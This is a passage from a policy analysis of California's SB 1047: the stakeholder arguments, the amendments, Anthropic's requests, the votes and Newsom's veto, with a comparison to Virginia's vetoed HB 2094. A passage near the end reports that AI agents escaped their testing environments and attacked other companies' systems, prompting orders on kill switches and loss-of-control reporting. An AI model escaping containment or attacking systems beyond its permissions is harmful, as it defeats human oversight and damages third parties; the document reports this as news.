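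Wiener gave the Senate committee a more technical version of this argument. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had been trained with about 10^25 operations. A model trained with ten times as many might therefore gain a dangerous ability that nobody had forecast, and the developer would find out only by testing.

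In August Hinton and Bengio wrote to California's leaders with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation, noting that it required no licence and left developers to assess their own risks.

The scientists who opposed the bill mostly objected to regulating models rather than what people do with them. Yann LeCun argued that governments should regulate applications, and that developers would stop developing the technology if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography would be a better use of regulation (*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024). Ng had spoken to Wiener and thought the amendments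 had not addressed the industry's concerns.

In an August opinion piece in *Fortune*, Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would penalise developers, discourage the release of open models (which anyone can download and modify) and so harm the academics who depend on them. Faculty and students at the University of California made a similar case in an open letter. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, told Local News Matters that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

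Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, took a position between the two camps. Jernite told Goldman that making developers more accountable fit the company's past positions, but that the bill overlooked large models trained by public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers. These groups might meet the size threshold but lack a company's legal department.

The two camps disagreed most about whether punishing misuse afterwards is enough. It often is for fraud or harassment, where the victim can be compensated and the threat of punishment deters others. It works much less well for a biological attack, the sort of harm the bill addressed, because no penalty could make up for the deaths and the attacker may not care about prison. The bill's opponents had better reason to doubt that a developer could foresee what strangers would do with an open model. Supporters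 did not show that the tests available in 2024 could settle that question.

### Who had a financial interest

Scientists on both sides had ties to companies or funders with a stake in the outcome. Among the opponents, Li had a startup, LeCun worked at Meta, and Stoica had co-founded Databricks, an AI company built on open software. Ng ran a fund that creates AI startups and had joined Amazon's board that spring. Among the supporters, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised xAI and had co-founded the safety company mentioned earlier. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, mocked the supporters as a list of groups from effective altruism, a movement that puts a high priority on extinction risks. Some of these groups had money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

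Ties to AI companies don't predict very well who supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton supported it, though he had worked until 2023 for Google, which opposed it. Elon Musk also supported it, though it would have regulated his company xAI. A person's interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their factual claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said they were defending small companies against a bill that would protect the market leaders, but their own interests were more complicated. Transformer pointed out that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI, and that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it, but that doesn't prove startups were safe, because a large company can dislike a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more.

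### Companies, their employees and members of Congress

The large developers opposed the bill more openly as it advanced. Transformer reported that in July the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to associations that did.

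Meta argued that the bill would deter companies from releasing open models, because they would fear being held responsible for everything others did with them. Meta had an unusually direct interest in this issue because its own open model, Llama, had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Google wrote that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI waited until late August to tell Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security.

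Wiener usually replied that these companies had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, to do the same tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate in 2023 that it was vital for companies like OpenAI to follow safety requirements, including external testing before release. A public promise carries no fines, so the companies weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Wiener thought they objected mainly to liability, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice agreed, telling Local News Matters that "liability is alien to tech."

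Some of the companies' own staff disagreed with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal rules required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. In September, the current and former employees who asked Newsom to sign the bill argued that their companies could feasibly test for severe harms and guard against them. They are fairly credible on feasibility because they knew the work involved and the current employees were contradicting their employers in public. They had less expertise on how the bill would affect startups.

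Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, whose districts took in much of Silicon Valley, wrote to the Assembly's speaker four days later. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most detailed scientific case against the bill of any politician. They argued that the standards and tests it relied on were badly underdeveloped, and cited research disputing earlier reports that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. They preferred federal controls on physical materials and equipment as a way to prevent biological or chemical attacks. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plans for public computing.

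Their doubts about testing are consistent with Painter's estimate, because a developer may be able to run a test in a few weeks while scientists still disagree about what a good result proves. But if the tests were that uncertain, confidence that the next models were safe would also have been hard to justify.

NetChoice (2024) and seven other trade groups soon quoted the members' letter when they asked Newsom to veto the bill. They also cited a new study as proof that language models pose no existential threat because they can't learn new skills independently. Even if that were right, it would not rule out people using a model to build weapons, which the bill was meant to prevent, because that doesn't require the model to learn anything by itself.

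### Polls and lobbying money

Both sides commissioned polls, and the questions largely explain the results. Supporters often cited a poll that David Binder Research ran for the Center for AI Safety, in which 77% of California respondents backed a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. Few people object to safety tests in the abstract, and the question didn't mention any costs.

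CalChamber's poll found 28% in favour and 46% against. CalChamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that some people expected companies and jobs to leave the state. The claim about startups was misleading, because the maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. A company could face a $10 million fine only if it had spent at least $100 million training one model. Neither poll is good evidence of what voters would have thought after hearing both sides.

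How much either side spent on lobbying over SB 1047 is unclear, because California's filings can lump all of an organisation's bills together.

### Checking the claims against the bill

The bill changed several times, so a claim that was fair in April could be wrong by August. Opponents' most common objection was that it would burden startups, which was a reasonable worry in April. The text then set no minimum cost for covered models, and it also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, cheaper models would have met that test. Wiener replied that covered models cost more than $100 million "today", which was true but didn't limit the bill's future reach.

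By the June hearing, the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it had cost more than $100 million. Only the legislature could change that figure, except for inflation adjustments. From then on, it was wrong to say that the bill regulated ordinary startups. But Wiener's claim that it affected only models costing $100 million was not quite right either, because the June text also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. That is 30% of the main computing threshold, so it might have cost about $30 million at the same prices, and less as computing became cheaper. Only a few startups could afford that.

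The claims about open models were better founded. Critics said that a developer couldn't shut down copies that other people had downloaded. In April, Senate staff described the shutdown duty as covering all copies and derivative models, on all computers. The June amendments answered that objection by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. But a developer still had to guard against catastrophic misuse of copies that other people had fine-tuned, up to the 3 × 10^25 limit. Assembly staff doubted that anyone could do this, noting that the behaviour of OpenAI's models begins to change after only 50 to 100 training examples, a tiny fraction of the limit.

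The California Chamber of Commerce overstated this problem. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August, compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever misuse an engine, and then holding them automatically liable for any harm. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the Chamber also objected in the alert that "reasonable care" was too vague. That was the better argument, because a cautious developer might not release an open model if it couldn't tell what a court would consider reasonable.

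Y Combinator's letter contained the least accurate claim, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about misuse was not a crime. The claim had some basis, since an executive would have had to swear to compliance with standards that even Senate staff found unclear. It no longer had any basis after the legislature removed the perjury provision in August.

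Wiener was also wrong about when the attorney general could sue. At the June hearing he said this could happen "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had skipped the safety evaluation, and he repeated the claim in an open letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. In July, Assembly Judiciary staff explained that the attorney general could sue a developer simply for failing to follow the bill's safety requirements, according to the analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). A court could order a shutdown only after actual harm or under an imminent threat, but fines required neither. An evaluation alone did not protect a developer, which also had to put reasonable safeguards in place and hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The industry was therefore right that developers could be penalized before any harm occurred, and this became one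 of the main subjects of the August amendments.

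## What the legislature changed in SB 1047, and who had asked for it

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, five times in the Senate and five in the Assembly, according to BillSponsor. The most important changes came in June, when the bill reached the Assembly, and in August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided whether to advance it.

The first change addressed the complaint about startups. After the Senate passed the bill in May, Wiener added the $100 million minimum cost and dropped the performance test that could have covered cheaper models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supported the bill, called this a severe weakening in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) and blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill. He was probably right about the industry pressure, because the change came soon after industry began giving heavy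 feedback. But the startup investors who gained most from the change kept opposing the bill.

### CalChamber's "catch-22"

Under the March text, as Senate Judiciary Committee staff described it, a developer could avoid most of the bill's other requirements by making a "positive safety determination" before training a model and certifying it to the state. To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. CalChamber (2024) called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible. By June, Wiener had renamed this provision the "limited duty exemption" and relaxed the test, so that a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe.

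CalChamber still objected that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but couldn't find out without training it. It said the bill therefore put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models altogether. CalChamber was right that the timing was awkward but wrong that the bill stopped training, because the exemption was optional. A developer that didn't claim it could still train a model if it first put a safety protocol, security measures and a means of shutdown in place. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption.

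Before the hearing on 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted CalChamber's argument at length and agreed that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that didn't exist yet. The committee then removed the exemption rather than widening it. Staff reasoned that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the computing threshold were risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. The change meant that every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks, even if the model was no more capable than ones already on the market.

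The legislature removed the exemption that CalChamber had attacked. That would count as a win for CalChamber in a simple tally of requests and results, but its members ended up with more duties than before. CalChamber was probably citing the flaw as a reason to reject the bill and had little interest in fixing the exemption, but staff were free to accept the criticism and choose their own fix.

The same committee made third-party audits mandatory. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The previous version had only told the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would oversee the law, to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The Future of Life Institute had asked for mandatory audits in April, but staff didn't say where the idea came from and may have thought of it themselves.

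Staff also tightened clauses that industry had not asked to change. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff looked the word up in a dictionary, concluded that it might only require developers to try, and replaced it with a prohibition. They also closed a loophole that might have let a developer escape its duties by copying its own model onto different machines.

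### Shutdown and open models

CalChamber had more success with the shutdown clause, but only on its narrow objection that developers had no way to shut down other people's copies of open models. The existing text was meant to exclude open models, but it described them as models the licensor had not licensed "on a discretionary basis", wording that CalChamber reasonably called difficult to interpret.

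The committee rewrote the clause so that a developer could put the off switch in the hardware it used and didn't have to be able to shut down modified copies outside its control. The new wording still listed "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. The legislature added "controlled by a developer" in August.

CalChamber's larger aim was to move liability to the user "who intended to do harm", but the committee didn't accept that. The original developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned, up to a limit on the computing power they used. The committee changed only that limit, from 25% of the computing power used to train the original model to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 operations. For a model trained with ten times as many, the limit fell from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25, so anyone doing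 substantial further training would take over responsibility much sooner. The change helped developers of the largest open models, but it didn't address fine-tuning that used little computing power, which worried them more.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 July with a revised enforcement section, which still allowed fines before any harm had occurred. Three weeks later Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It made the offer in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee the bill had to pass.

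Anthropic accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state penalise a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's own protocol was less than a year old. Its executives had spent months writing it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic thought that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might well require the wrong precautions and lock companies into them.

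Anthropic preferred deterrence. Companies would choose their own precautions, and if a weakness in them contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that this was fairer for AI than for most products, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan one.

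The argument about immature standards was a good one, and the bill's critics in Congress made a similar point. But deterrence is also weak when a company doesn't expect a disaster or couldn't pay for one. Anthropic wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risks could ignore them "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its proposal closely resembled the policy it already followed, so the law would have required little change from it while binding rivals that did less. Anthropic's experience makes its views on whether a safety protocol is practical useful, but it is less neutral about which other duties developers could do without.

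### Scoring the requests

The letter contained six main requests and nine minor ones. The table compares them with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the main requests in the first six rows. "Partly" means the legislature did some of what Anthropic asked.

| Request | Result | What the final text did | Earlier critics or promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the Frontier Model Division | Granted | Abolished it, but kept a supervisory board and gave some powers to another agency | Other critics had attacked it |
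| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Partly | Limited the main fines to harm or imminent risk, but allowed injunctions at any time | Wiener had promised to restructure enforcement |
| Make the quality of a protocol count in judging "reasonable care" | Granted | Listed it as a relevant factor | An earlier version had a similar provision |
| Drop uniform pricing of models and computing power | Granted | Removed the section | None found |
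| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Kept them | None found |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protected reports of any breach of the safety duties or any unreasonable risk | Wiener had promised to expand protection |
| Demand less exact test plans | Partly | Moved the detail from before training to before release | None found |
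| Allow outside testing before a model has passed its own tests | Granted | Exempted reasonable evaluation | None found |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Granted | Required only an ordinary signed statement | CalChamber and Y Combinator had objected |
| Exclude military operations from "critical harm" and drop its catch-all clause | Refused | Did neither | None found |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly | Required publication, but also a copy for the attorney general | None found |
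| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Narrowed the duties but kept contractors in | None found |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | Set a $10 million minimum without the 10% alternative | None found |
| Let developers secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Partly | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but offered no alternative | None found |
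| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Refused | Kept 72 hours | None found |

The legislature granted five requests, partly granted six and refused four. The attainment ratio is 53% if a partly granted request counts as half ((5 + 3) ÷ 15), 33% if it counts as zero, and 73% if it counts as one. Some of these marks are debatable. For example, the legislature removed the Division but kept some of its work, so a stricter scorer would mark that request as partly granted.

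Four of the successes had other possible causes. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball had warned that a new regulator would look for more things to regulate. CalChamber had complained about criminal liability in June, and Y Combinator had warned of jail in its letter. Wiener had promised the Assembly in June that he would restructure enforcement.

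The idea behind the clause on the quality of protocols also predates Anthropic's letter. The June version required the Division to draft model jury instructions on whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The final text uses the same three words in its list of factors for judging reasonable care. Anthropic may have persuaded legislators to move the idea into the main enforcement section.

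Subtracting these four requests removes 3.5 points and leaves 4.5 out of 15, or 30%. Of the six main requests, only the removal of uniform pricing remains. Even 30% could be too high, because other groups may have asked for some of the same things in unpublished letters.

### How much the letter itself mattered

The 30% figure probably understates Anthropic's influence, because the order of events suggests that its letter mattered most on a request that others had also made. In June, the Assembly committee strengthened the Frontier Model Division by giving it power over auditors and computing thresholds, but by mid-August the Division had been removed. Anthropic had offered its support in return for changes, which the Division's other critics had not. Wiener publicly acknowledged the company's role in a statement on 15 August, quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves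 Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. He said the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted, but that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed".

Wiener had a reason to emphasise this, since a governor might find it harder to call a bill unworkable if a frontier developer had helped to write it. The statement is still better evidence than a match between two texts, because a legislator rarely benefits from admitting that a company changed a bill.

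Saving money could also explain why the Appropriations Committee removed the Division, a new state office. But the Division was supposed to cover its costs by charging developers fees, so the saving may have been small. Cost can't explain the limits on fines or the removal of uniform pricing.

Legislators also made changes in August that Anthropic hadn't asked for. They moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026, although the bill by then required only a yearly audit and a published report, not a certificate before release. They enlarged the supervisory board from five members to nine, and planned to place CalCompute within the University of California if possible. They also clarified that a harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. Wiener had told the Assembly in June that he would work on the board, CalCompute and the information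 exemption, so those three changes aren't evidence of Anthropic's influence.

The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance", which CalChamber had called impossible to give, with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use. Within days, CalChamber complained that "reasonable care" was too vague.

### Changes that went further than they seemed

Anthropic's request on enforcement had the odd result of roughly reversing the rules for fines and injunctions (court orders to do something or to stop). Under the June text, the attorney general could seek fines at any time but could get an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text allowed injunctions over any violation but the main fines only after harm or an imminent risk.

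This gave developers more on fines than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic was willing to let the state act before any harm against a company that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that lied about it. Under the final text, a developer that simply refused to publish one would probably have faced a court order but no fine. The later fines were also small compared with the harms. The maximum for a first violation with a $100 million model was $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million damage threshold for many of the catastrophes the bill covered. Courts could also award damages, which might have been far larger.

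The change on outside testing also made the bill stricter in one respect. The July text restricted "commercial or public" use of a model that its developer hadn't assessed. The August text exempted training and reasonable evaluation so that outside evaluators could test models, but it extended the restriction to almost every other use. A company would therefore have had to assess a model before using it internally, for example to write its own software.

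The fine-tuning amendment seems to contain a mistake. Legislators added a $10 million threshold to two definitions. It worked as intended in the definition of a new covered model, where nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning became responsible for the result. The other definition set out which copies remained the original developer's responsibility, and it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies with cheaper fine-tuning, which Assembly staff had worried about in June. Mowshowitz read the bill as making the original developer responsible for these copies, and legislators presumably meant the same. A court might have agreed, but the error suggests that the drafters were in a hurry.

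Removing the perjury penalty was an easier concession for Wiener, because developers still had to submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* connects the amendments to disputed claims about the bill, and the claim about jail was one of the least accurate.

### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). That is close to the 53% in the count above. Amodei now thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain.

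This was not a formal endorsement. In its July letter, Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature made every change, and warned that it might not support a bill with just some of them. But Amodei did say that companies like Anthropic could probably comply without much difficulty. Newsom was hearing the opposite from most of the industry, so this was probably the most useful part of his letter for the bill's supporters.

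Amodei still worried most that the audits would bring back prescriptive regulation. The state's Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Developers didn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but an unfavourable public report would be hard to ignore. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He thought these problems were manageable if officials used their powers with restraint.

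Amodei disagreed with opponents who wanted to wait for Congress. He thought AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, arguing that they had paid too little attention to burdensome side effects until very late.

Anthropic got one of its refused requests a year later, in SB 53. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in 2025 that the bill gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if there was an imminent threat. The 2024 score doesn't include this change, and crediting the July letter with the later deadline would require evidence from SB 53's own history.

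### Why most opponents stayed opposed

Many opponents raised objections that the legislature could not meet by amending the bill, only by dropping it. CalChamber had argued since April that regulating AI safety should be left to the federal government, and OpenAI said the same in August.

Lofgren and Eshoo are the clearest example of opponents whom the amendments did not win over, because they had seen the changes when they wrote on 19 August. They praised the bill's author for "great improvements" and singled out the new public reporting, but still opposed the bill because of its "underlying construct". Removing the Division or the perjury clause did not address their doubts about safety testing or their view that Congress should handle the subject.

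Developers of open models, such as Meta, also had a practical reason to stay opposed. Even after the August changes, the bill would have required them to guard against catastrophic misuse of models they could not recall after release.

Tactics probably played a part too, since by late August the bill's opponents were hoping for a veto, and publicly admitting that the bill had improved would have made one less likely. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of the bill complains that no opponent ever seemed to change their mind. The writer isn't neutral, but the votes don't suggest that the amendments won many people over either.

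### The votes and what the concessions bought

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
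| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

BillSponsor took these figures from the official record. On the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the count as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

Opposition grew as the bill became milder. The Senate gives the best comparison because it voted on both versions. One senator voted against the stricter text in May and nine voted against the softer one in August, though six more senators cast votes the second time. The amendments may have prevented even more opposition, but lobbying also intensified over the summer and seems to have outweighed any goodwill the changes earned.

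Mowshowitz makes the best case that the amendments improved the bill. He thought the legislature was right to remove uniform pricing, which had little to do with catastrophes and could have distorted the market for computing power. The new text also required companies to publish their protocols, so outside researchers could find weaknesses before an accident. He had called the June version severely weakened, but described the August one as "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

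He was less happy about enforcement. He called the move to fines after harm "a big compromise" and found it "rather scary" for catastrophic risks. He also regretted losing the Division, because he thought the state badly needed officials who understood frontier models. An injunction could still have stopped a reckless developer, but only if the attorney general's office spotted the problem and persuaded a court in time. Without the Division, the office would have had less technical help.

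The amendments look like a poor trade for support. Wiener gave up early fines and a specialist regulator in exchange for one cautious letter, while most of the industry and the bill's critics in Congress did not change their positions. The trade makes more sense if the bill was in danger in the Appropriations Committee, which could have stopped it on 15 August without giving a reason. No public document shows whether Wicks would have let the earlier version pass.

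## Vetoes, veto threats and the reasons governors gave

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. A veto message is unusually direct evidence of why a bill failed, because the governor who rejected the bill also signed the explanation. But governors write these messages for companies and voters as well as for legislators.

Governors also reuse wording in their veto messages. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) shows that Newsom gave the same paragraph about budget discipline as a reason for vetoing at least eight bills that year, on subjects from hydrogen fuel to school meals. His 2024 message on SB 1047 had no such paragraph, and the reasons he gave in it were specific enough to compare with the bill, the opponents' letters and his later decisions.

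### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger, since a fairly small model trained on biological data might help someone build a weapon. But that is a reason to regulate some smaller models as well as the largest ones. He also wanted a law that could adapt as the technology changed. The bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the definition of a covered model, but not the $100 million minimum, so the agency couldn't have added models that cost less than that.

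The industry had not asked for the bill to cover more models. NetChoice and its allies had objected even to the agency's power to revise the definition, because companies could not be sure which models the law would cover. Amid complaints about the bill's effect on startups, Wiener had dropped the performance test, which would have covered some cheaper models. Newsom was therefore partly faulting the bill for a concession Wiener had made to its critics.

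Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This resembles Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications, and NetChoice's objection that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". But Newsom was talking about sensitive uses by legitimate organisations, such as a hospital choosing treatments, while NetChoice wanted the state to punish people who set out to do harm. Rules for hospital software would do little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to design a pathogen.

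Newsom added that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That was misleading, because the duties fell mainly on the model's developer. A shop that used the model to answer emails would have had none. The developer would have had to pay for testing even if most of its customers used the model for harmless tasks, but it could not know in advance what all of them would do.

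His last main objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly AI systems were improving and when they might become dangerous. Of the earlier letters, Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August came closest to this argument, because they thought safety testing was too immature to support the bill.

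In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it. That doesn't fully answer Newsom, since expert support is not an analysis, and the bill's computing threshold came from a federal executive order rather than a measurement of when models become dangerous. But Wiener had given the Senate committee a rough argument about where the technology was heading, and the bill's main remedy was to make developers collect better evidence by testing their models.

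### What the message left out

Newsom rejected two common industry arguments. NetChoice had called the harms "entirely theoretical", and Newsom wrote in response to such claims that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". OpenAI and CalChamber wanted to leave the subject to the federal government, but he wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

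Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face enforceable consequences. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with a veto because, as he pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol.

Newsom's veto message did not mention the objections that companies and investors had pressed hardest: open models, developers' liability for what other people do, the vagueness of "reasonable care" and the cost to startups. Nor did it mention NetChoice's more technical point that regulators would struggle to work out the "average market price" of computing power, because large customers negotiate their own discounts. Newsom came closest to the industry's case when he warned about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

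The opponents asked for a veto and got one, so they won completely as measured by preference attainment. The veto message is much weaker evidence that their arguments persuaded the governor. CalChamber (2024) thanked him and repeated its own argument that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global hub for it.

### What Newsom did about the same problems later

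On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, would help the state develop its own safeguards. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Like SB 1047, it focuses on the biggest developers and applies to their models regardless of how customers use them. Newsom had objected to both features in SB 1047, but he was evidently willing to accept them, at least in a law that demanded less. His demand for evidence is more consistent with what he did, because SB 53 drew on the experts' report.

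Newsom went much further in September 2026. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems, according to *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story in the Lost Coast Outpost. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom told state agencies to advise him on a "kill switch" for frontier models, on placing outside auditors inside developers' laboratories, and on requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model. SB 1047 would have required both outside audits and a means of shutdown.

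The agencies' advice went beyond the vetoed bill. It included state safety standards for all AI companies, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards for all companies would address the complaint about smaller models. But these were still recommendations in November 2026, and most required action by the legislature.

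Newsom changed course after new information emerged, which is some evidence that he meant what he had written in 2024 about acting on demonstrated risks. But the same incidents alarmed voters, Anthropic's chief executive had called for outside monitoring and slower development, and Newsom was a likely presidential candidate for 2028. Tougher rules were therefore becoming more popular and less politically damaging to him at the same time as the evidence for them improved.

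Later events also showed a weakness in waiting for evidence. Hinton and Bengio had supported SB 1047 because they thought dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone predicted them. Newsom did get better evidence by waiting, but much of it was attacks that had already happened.

### Youngkin's veto in Virginia

On 24 March 2025, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the automated-decision bill HB 2094, and the House of Delegates sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy. The law firm Davis Polk's *Virginia Governor Vetoes AI Bill Targeting Algorithmic Discrimination* notes that many had viewed the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. SB 1047 had also been vetoed despite a milder text.

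In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He said that Virginia already had laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and that the bill's "rigid framework" would burden small firms and startups that lacked large legal departments. He warned that the state would lose jobs and investment, and said his administration had helped launch 10,000 startups.

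On 19 February, the day before the legislature passed the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made both arguments when it asked him for a veto. It wanted the state to rely on existing laws first and complained that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's consumer data law, gave small businesses no explicit relief.

The Chamber's letter came first and closely matches Youngkin's reasons, but that isn't enough to show that it persuaded him. These are standard arguments against business regulation, and he had been promoting startups long before the letter. He didn't repeat the letter's more distinctive points, such as the bill's poor fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, or promise the review of existing law that the Chamber had offered to help with. The letter probably supported a decision he was already inclined to make.

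The argument about existing law is partly right, because using software does not excuse an employer that discriminates. But a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved or be able to find out how it treated other people. The impact assessments that HB 2094 required can provide some of that information. Whether they justify the cost depends partly on their quality, which critics of the bill also doubted.

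One of those critics was EPIC, a non-profit that campaigns for privacy. Its *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) welcomed the veto, arguing that the bill's many exemptions meant it would have protected almost nobody. Youngkin rejected the bill for being too strict, and his message included none of EPIC's arguments. A simple comparison of requests and results would still give EPIC the same perfect score as the Chamber, because EPIC got the outcome it preferred.

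Youngkin supported some rules on AI. In 2024 he had issued an executive order setting safeguards for its use by state agencies, which placed no comparable burden on private companies in general. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High Risk AI Bill* adds a political explanation, that the veto fitted the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. This is plausible, but hard to separate from Youngkin's own views, which also favored less regulation.

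### Workplace decisions, chatbots and algorithms

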